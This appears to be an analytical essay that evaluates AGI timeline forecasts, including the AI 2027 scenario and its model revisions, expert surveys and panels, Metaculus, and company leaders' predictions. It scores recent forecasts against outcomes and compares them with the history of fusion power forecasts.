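Headlines about these forecasts often confuse the scenario, the model's output and the authors' own views. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described superhuman coders and then superintelligence arriving in 2027, which was earlier than its main authors' median forecasts.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
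| April 2025 | Events like those in *AI 2027* | 2028 | Early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The project's contributors disagreed with one another. One of them, the forecasting company FutureSearch, explained in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) why it thought superhuman coders were less likely to arrive soon. An outside review, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the claim that the project rested on rigorous modeling.

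The December model gave that critic some support. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering AI's estimated effect on research before full coding automation. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Accounting for the compute that experiments need added about a year, and slower projected growth in compute and staff added about another. New parameter estimates added the last year. Better modeling therefore accounts for more of the change than new evidence does, though about seven months of the change came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted.

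Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians moved by less than the model's output, because they had not fully trusted the old version.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. Newer models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new rate, that second change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

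In August the forecasters largely replaced time horizons with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The level needed for an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20, and that the amount above 1 would double every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

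Extrapolating time horizons and revenue gave him nearly the same date, which made him more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs and thresholds for all three himself. His forecast also fitted the team's estimate that progress was at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from the 65% first calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

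### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the team's fastest.

The inputs explain much of the surprise. At Kokotajlo's growth rate, an uplift of 2 in August would reach about 2.5 in November. Even if AI sped up all research labor by that much, not only coding, Cotra's 2026 model would give an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 1.4. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require labor to be four to six times as productive. So either AI was already helping far more than the forecasters had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues explored possible faults in their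 model but reached no firm conclusion.

They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
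| Extend the growing effect of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a small feedback model by Davidson, assuming that software progress alone can keep accelerating | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives 2027 even without further acceleration, because recent progress has been so fast. The last method gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and because the simulations it keeps usually start with better research taste. The date is later if those simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, since this implies that AI's effect on research is growing more slowly than in most of the other simulations.

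All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Using several methods makes the case look stronger than it is, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress was a temporary surge, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of these dates would move later together.

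Filtering the simulations has its own problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 and a 96% chance to one of 1.2, and thinks METR would be five times as likely to report 1.7 if it were true. A report of 1.7 should raise her 4% to only about 17%. To go much higher, she has to decide that her model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues decided that theirs was, but their filtered forecast keeps the same equations and parameter ranges and takes its dates from the rare simulations that matched. Their straight-line method does not have this problem, and it still gives 2027.

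### Replies from critics

Tadepalli (2026) had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* concerns what happens after AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Model treats expertise in every other field as a further milestone of the same research. People with later timelines often think AI will need slow-to-collect data from those fields, such as the results of long projects. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this point. The objection does not affect the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but it weakens the forecast that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

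He also thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. The company might have bought some of that compute because of AI, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

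His third argument is a test of the productivity gains that staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he says, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. This assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so matching a sevenfold speedup would take 49 times the staff. OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, and their median answer was to give up 40% of headcount. Under the same assumption, that implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

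This is a better question than asking people how productive they feel. But OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so their answers exclude whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also worked at a different company. The true figure for Anthropic could be well above 1.3 and still far below seven.

Naam also found that, at 80% success, the time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those either OpenAI or Google had measured internally. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts that depend on time horizons. It matters less for the November forecast, which relies mainly on the pace of research. Still, a company whose AI cannot reliably finish long, messy tasks will find it hard to do without human researchers.

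Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but somewhat too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

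## Surveys, expert panels and public predictions, and how they have scored

In a survey, many people give an overall judgment, which can allow for missing abilities, politics or anything else they think relevant, whereas a forecasting model can include only what its builders know how to put into an equation. Surveys have given much later dates for AGI than the latest forecasting models. Some shorter-range forecasts from the same kinds of people can now be checked, and most predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

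### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 survey, it contacted half of the people who had published the year before at two leading conferences, and 738 answered. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could reach from six leading venues. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%).

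The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report that it then moved to 2047 in little more than a year, while the forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time.

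The 2023 forecast also gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. AI Impacts averages everyone's curves, so a typical researcher may not have given it 10%. The average would be the same if one researcher in ten were certain it would arrive by then and the other nine thought it impossible.

Most of the researchers were also unconvinced by research feedback, the idea that AI will speed up AI research, which drives the model forecasts with the earliest arrival dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 299 of them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Only 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it was unlikely to be.

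### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts assigned its 2023 questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the 69-year gap between the two milestones did not come from asking different kinds of people. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years.

A difference in wording may explain part of the 69-year gap. Researchers answering the question about tasks had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but those answering the question about occupations did not. A researcher who expects a major war might therefore give a later date for occupations. But researchers would have to think disruption very likely for this to explain the whole gap.

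People who got the occupation question first had to name one of the last jobs they expected machines to take over. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions. Three years later, programming and mathematics are the fields where AI has advanced most.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which they would give high-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. AI Impacts weighted the two groups equally to produce the published date of 2047.

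A respondent with only a vague opinion could easily produce such a gap. She might say 20 years when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%. But she might give 10%, 30% and 60% when asked for the probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, because those numbers seem to rise at a reasonable rate, and a straight line between the last two reaches 50% at about 33 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, since they describe nearly the same event. His result is a 20% chance of that event by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts had itself warned about using only one of the questions. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), it called the headline date biased because the date left out the answers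 about full automation.

Individual researchers' answers are not very stable either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, while researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060. Forecasts can therefore shift by a decade or so between surveys without any clear change in the evidence.

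### Who answers

With a response rate of 15%, the results could be heavily biased. People who think about AGI a lot might be more likely to answer, and they might also expect it sooner. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, sending reminders and offering $50. Its *FAQ* says that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have left because they disliked the questions.

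Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, researchers with more than 1,000 citations at 69%, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%. The last group matters most for timelines because its members expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. If they made up two fifths of the people contacted, weighting their answers to match that share would move the combined date earlier by less than a year.

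That is tiny compared with the 17-year effect of the question's form. Selection by opinion is harder to rule out, because nobody knows what the other 85% think, but the wording has been shown to cause large errors.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts.

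The panel's AGI test covers only non-physical work. In April and May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

That assumption makes the forecast sound more confident than it is. Multiplying each of the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough forecast without it:

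| AGI arrives by | If it arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists, so forecasters are predicting the panel's opinion rather than the technology directly. That agreement could come years after AGI itself if people disagree over which tasks count. A forecaster who expects such a delay should give a later date than she would for the technology.

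In 2025 the institute misreported the answers to an earlier question about opinions. It had described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each one as the closest match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance that the average expert gave that scenario. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of her colleagues to choose the fastest scenario, would also have answered 23%. A blogger known as titotal helped to expose the error, and the institute corrected its report, according to an update in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The original version had already spread, and a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 23% as the chance of the fastest scenario.

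The panel's other answers from spring 2026 don't fit well with its AGI dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts must think AI could change the world as much as farming while failing the institute's AGI test. They may be right, but then the test is a poor guide to when AI becomes extremely important.

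Forecasts rose only slightly over nine months of rapid progress. Experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI would be in 2040, using a scale where level 7 is the most important technology of a decade and level 8 is the most important of a century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Opinions about the route, and Metaculus

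For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about the route to AGI instead of its arrival date. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

This is the best survey evidence that current designs are a distant route to AGI, but it is hard to turn into a probability, because someone who gives scaling a 40% chance and someone who gives it 2% could both choose "unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning was new at the time of the survey, and many people who doubted scaling were thinking of bigger pretraining runs.

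Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and change them at any time. The site combines them, giving more weight to recent ones. Its main AGI question requires one system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio;
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions;
- score at least 90% on average on MMLU, the broad exam used to test Chinchilla, with at least 75% in every subject;
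- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for milestones of this kind had fallen from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. That gives a date around 2030, some 20 years before the panel's, but the two forecasts are for very different events. The Metaculus test has no cost limit and does not require a product, so a laboratory demonstration would be enough. A system could pass it without being able to do anyone's job for a week, while one that could do all office work would fail if it could not assemble the model car.

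Metaculus forecasters can react to news immediately, but they read the same news and the same forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the predicted dates published by 14 forecasters and the Metaculus community. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Metaculus and several of the forecasters moved theirs later, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Every forecaster who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

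Surveys, markets and models have all shifted toward earlier dates, but these methods are only partly independent. ChatGPT influenced all of them, and a survey respondent may already have read about a model's forecast. This overlap weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift is stronger evidence because the methods are independent.

FutureSearch instead concludes that a forecaster who can already tell which way she will move her date next should move it now. If new evidence keeps moving a group's forecasts in the same direction, its members have probably been reacting too slowly. The reversal in 2025 makes this less clear for AGI timelines, since anyone who had extrapolated the shift toward earlier dates from 2023 would have been wrong for most of that year.

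### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies have given the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger cites a range of 2026 to 2029 for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that some leaders expected AGI within one to four years.

Few leaders have said exactly what they mean by AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an exception, although he avoids the term. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. According to FutureSearch, his median forecast shifted to a later date during 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given a less aggressive forecast of five to ten years.

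Predicting short timelines helps these companies raise money and hire people. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and a company with about $895 billion of future spending commitments needs investors to believe in rapid progress. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that AI companies can seem like propagandists when they talk up the benefits. But the leaders see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their forecasts may still be well informed. Some skeptics, such as Yann LeCun, also have financial interests.

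Employees share much of their leaders' optimism. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

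Some of this gap comes from the work people do. Anthropic employs many programmers, and AI is better at programming than at most jobs. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, so the survey cannot separate what the staff have learned from what they already believed.

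### How recent forecasts have scored

Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and reviewed the results in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but not by much, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

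| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
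| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Effect on economic growth and employment | Most forecasters: small so far | Small so far |

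The revenue figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The original sources support most of these results. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is a rate of $68 billion a year, close to Todd's figure. The time-horizon result is a little weaker than he suggests. He writes that AI had already reached the expected three hours in April, but METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published on May 8, was still slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians, though both groups had expected AI to take the rest of the year to get there.

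Their longer-range forecasts for the same measure look worse. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027.

Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's odds of solving a problem. Doubling the odds from 10% gives about 18%, not 12%. A forecaster who adds the same number of percentage points each year will therefore predict much too slow a rise once a model starts to make progress.

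*AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts, even though many readers considered it extreme. Todd thinks events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in the scenario, in line with its authors' own estimate.

Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. He predicted that the leading companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's growth has since slowed.

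### The forecast about famous mathematics problems

The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than 1,000 researchers forecast when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median forecast was about 2054. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

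The researchers' forecasts had not been getting more accurate. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for the same kind of problem was 2050, 27 years away. The respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 22 years and to write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19. They gave an even chance of AI installing the wiring in a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected it to do either of those tasks.

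The institute's panel came closer. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Unlike a date of 2054, this forecast allowed for it happening in 2026. But if the chance was the same each year until it happened, 60% over 15 years implies only about 6% for the first year.

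Even people with short timelines were surprised. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### Optimistic predictions that failed

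Some famous predictions erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, and by September five of them had come due. Only one had come true: Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- **Radiologists.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.
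- **Code.** Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- **Agents.** Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- **Superhuman intelligence.** Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five predictions are such a small sample that one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The site also chooses the most prominent predictions, which people tend to repeat because they are extreme. Its operators use two AI models to check the verdicts.

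The verdicts depend on what the site measures. Hinton's statement was about whether AI would read scans better than doctors, but the site graded whether hospitals needed fewer radiologists. An AI could read scans better and still leave radiologists with plenty of work, because they also talk to patients and colleagues and carry legal responsibility.

Altman's and Amodei's predictions were much less wrong than Musk's. Programmers began to rely on agents around December 2025, and by autumn 2026 AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Both fit Todd's rule that leaders' predictions come true a little late. Musk's prediction has still not come true a year after its deadline.

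Older forecasts of AGI have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third placed AGI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', as were predictions current in 2012 to those that had already failed.

A forecast that always puts AGI about 20 years away contains no information about when it will arrive. Forecasters may choose that distance because it is close enough to interest people but too far off to be proved wrong soon. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait instead fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 or 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. But in 2026 the institute's panel, which used a different test and different people, again put AGI 24 years away.

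### What a good short-range record is worth

The misses in Todd's review are less damning than the same number of unrelated errors would be, because many of them may come from one mistaken belief, that progress would return to its old trend after speeding up in 2024. Anyone who believed this would have underestimated scores on FrontierMath and programming tests, time horizons, and probably revenue.

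Correcting that belief would change some AGI dates far more than others. Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster gave 2050 as her date because she thought the remaining progress would take 24 years at the pace she expected. If the real pace is twice as fast, those 24 years become 12 and her date becomes 2038. Another forecaster gave 2050 because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that learns on the job. Faster progress on benchmarks gives him little reason to change his date unless the benchmarks test that ability.

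In the mathematics forecast, Wladawsky-Berger reports, the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts gave an 81% chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. If the chance is the same in each of the 15 years, these forecasts imply about a 10.5% and a 2.3% chance in the first year. The early solution was about 4.5 times as likely under the optimists' forecast, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the optimists about 82% of her trust on this subject.

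It is uncertain how much of that should carry over to AGI. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning and repeated attempts. So far, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly test scores and sales would rise, while the well-known failed predictions about radiologists and agents overestimated how soon AI would do people's jobs. The institute's definition of AGI involves both tests and jobs, because it requires AI to pass a test of skill across whole occupations. The people who were right about FrontierMath have not yet shown that they can predict when AI will do the messy parts of an accountant's work.

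The track record of AGI forecasts cannot yet support people who predict early dates. Forecasts of AGI by 2010 or 2025 have failed, but a forecast of 2050 can fail only if AGI arrives much earlier or has not arrived by then. Until one of those things happens, the only settled forecasts will be early ones that failed, even if the next early date is correct. Sarma and colleagues similarly list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

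The leaders' record shows that uncertainty grows quickly with the length of a forecast. If the events they predict take one to three times as long as they say, a forecast made in early 2026 of AGI in one to four years becomes a range from 2027 to 2038. Todd found that ratio for predictions about the next six months, when the companies already had much of the work under way. AGI also depends on steps that nobody has started, so the true range is probably wider.

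## Fusion power and other long-running projects as comparisons

Too few AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates to show whether early or late dates deserve more trust, so people often argue by comparison with other technologies. The usual comparison is fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s and which an old joke says will always be 30 years away. Fusion forecasts missed by decades even though researchers know the physics of what they want to build and agree on how to measure their distance from it, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage.

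### What a reactor has to achieve

A fusion reactor would release energy by merging light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus merges with a tritium nucleus, they form helium and a fast neutron and release about a million times as much energy as a chemical reaction in a fire. But nuclei repel each other, so this happens only at around 100 million degrees or more.

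At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Contact with a wall would cool the plasma or vaporize the wall, so most projects hold the plasma in a magnetic field, often inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. The main alternative is to fire lasers at a small capsule of fuel, which implodes and burns before it can fly apart.

In 1955 John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out what such machines need. His result concerns the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. As Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain, Q depends on three quantities:

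- **Density (n):** the number of nuclei per cubic meter. Denser fuel has more collisions.
- **Temperature (T):** physicists measure it in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees.
- **Energy confinement time (τ):** how quickly the plasma loses its heat, calculated as the energy it holds divided by the rate at which energy leaks out.

The triple product, n × T × τ, is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and its energy confinement time. A tokamak at about 20 keV needs a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV·s/m³ to reach Q = 1, where fusion releases as much energy as the heating delivers. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, aims for Q = 10. Its design values of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, 20 keV and 3.7 seconds give a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

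The triple product can be misleading, because a longer confinement time can make up for low density but not for low temperature. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories passed a triple product of 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV, which is far too cold for Q = 1.

A power plant also needs much more than Q = 1. Suppose a laser turns 10% of its electricity into light, and the plant turns 40% of the fusion heat into electricity. Each megajoule (MJ) of light then takes 10 MJ of electricity to produce. At Q = 25, the plant generates only the 10 MJ that the laser uses, so it has nothing to sell. At Q = 100, it generates 40 MJ and can sell 30. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical plant needs a Q of at least about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

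### The trend that stopped just short

Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, list the results of decades of experiments. These were some of the best tokamak results of their time:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Share of the level for Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.002% |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1% |
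| 1978 | Alcator A | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 12% |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 61% |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 79% |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 1.7 years. In 1995 it was a third of a doubling short of the level for Q = 1. Extending the trend would have put tokamaks at that level within a year and at ITER's design value by about 2000. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), by an anonymous plasma physicist, calculates a similar doubling time and says the trend pointed to a commercial reactor in 2005.

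Thirty years later, no tokamak had beaten the 1995 figure. JET's final campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, produced record amounts of energy, but their gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. (Their purpose was to practice long pulses for ITER, so they were not failed attempts at the record.)

The reviewer's explanation is that physicists had done as much as they could with medium-sized machines. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so the obvious next step was a tokamak about twice the size of JET. No country would pay for one alone. A forecaster could not have foreseen this from the measurements up to 1995, because the obstacle was national budgets.

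### Ignition, and the projects of late 2026

Laser fusion was the first to reach Q = 1, on December 5, 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California, which exists mainly for nuclear weapons research, released 1.5 times as much fusion energy as its lasers delivered to the target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that a shot in April 2025 produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. That was still the record when Evangelista (2026) described ignition as repeatable in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*.

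This is far short of what a power plant would need. The facility could fire about once a day in 2022, whereas a plant would have to fire about once a second. One 8.6 MJ shot a day averages 100 watts of heat, about as much as a person gives off at rest. The laboratory has temporarily lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn optics. A planned upgrade to 2.6 MJ could allow yields above 30 MJ, for a gain of about 12.

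ITER will begin research in 2034 and full-power operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039 or later, according to US ITER (2026).

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, may get there much sooner with SPARC, a tokamak it is building. SPARC's magnets use a newer kind of superconductor that makes them stronger. Stronger magnets confine the plasma better, so the machine can be much smaller than ITER, and the reviewer puts its cost at about a tenth of ITER's. Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* reports that SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026 and that the company expected to finish construction in early to mid 2027. When construction began in 2021, the company planned to finish in 2025, so construction is now expected to take about six years instead of four.

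*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives the company's case for reaching Q = 1. SPARC is designed for a Q above 10, which leaves a wide margin, and outside physicists mainly worried about whether anyone could make the magnets. Engineers have now tested 13 of the main coils and found them nearly identical. Shankland works for the company, but the argument is good because everything except the magnets follows decades of tokamak experience.

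Helion, a company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, had aimed to produce electricity from a 50-megawatt plant by 2028. It now aims for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

In a 2026 survey of 56 fusion companies, 71% expected a fusion plant to supply commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). The article describes this as growing confidence, because just over two thirds had expected it in 2021. But the figure was 84% in a survey taken between those two, which World Nuclear News covered in *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The companies that answer may differ from one survey to the next, so neither the rise since 2021 nor the fall from 84% means much.

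### The record of predicted dates

A 2023 literature review in the Journal of Fusion Energy tested the joke. The reviewers found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said how far away fusion was, and fitted curves to the answers. For a first plant that supplies electricity, the curve gives these waits:

| When researchers made the forecast | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
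| About 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| About 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| About 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The reviewers conclude that the joke is wrong, since the wait has changed and is now getting shorter. The implied dates are more useful. Between 1992 and 2012, the date slipped by 29 years, so the wait grew by nine years. Between 2012 and 2022, the date did not move, as one would expect of a project on schedule.

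That second finding is fragile. The reviewers fitted a cubic curve, whose ends depend heavily on a few points, and they searched partly for phrases such as "years away", which would turn up people repeating the joke. They also counted a quotation from an older work as the opinion of the person quoting it. With a straight line fitted to the same data, the predicted wait falls by only 2.5 to 4.3 years per decade, depending on whether the forecast is for a first plant or a commercial one. If the forecasts had been accurate, it would have fallen by ten years per decade.

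### Money or engineering

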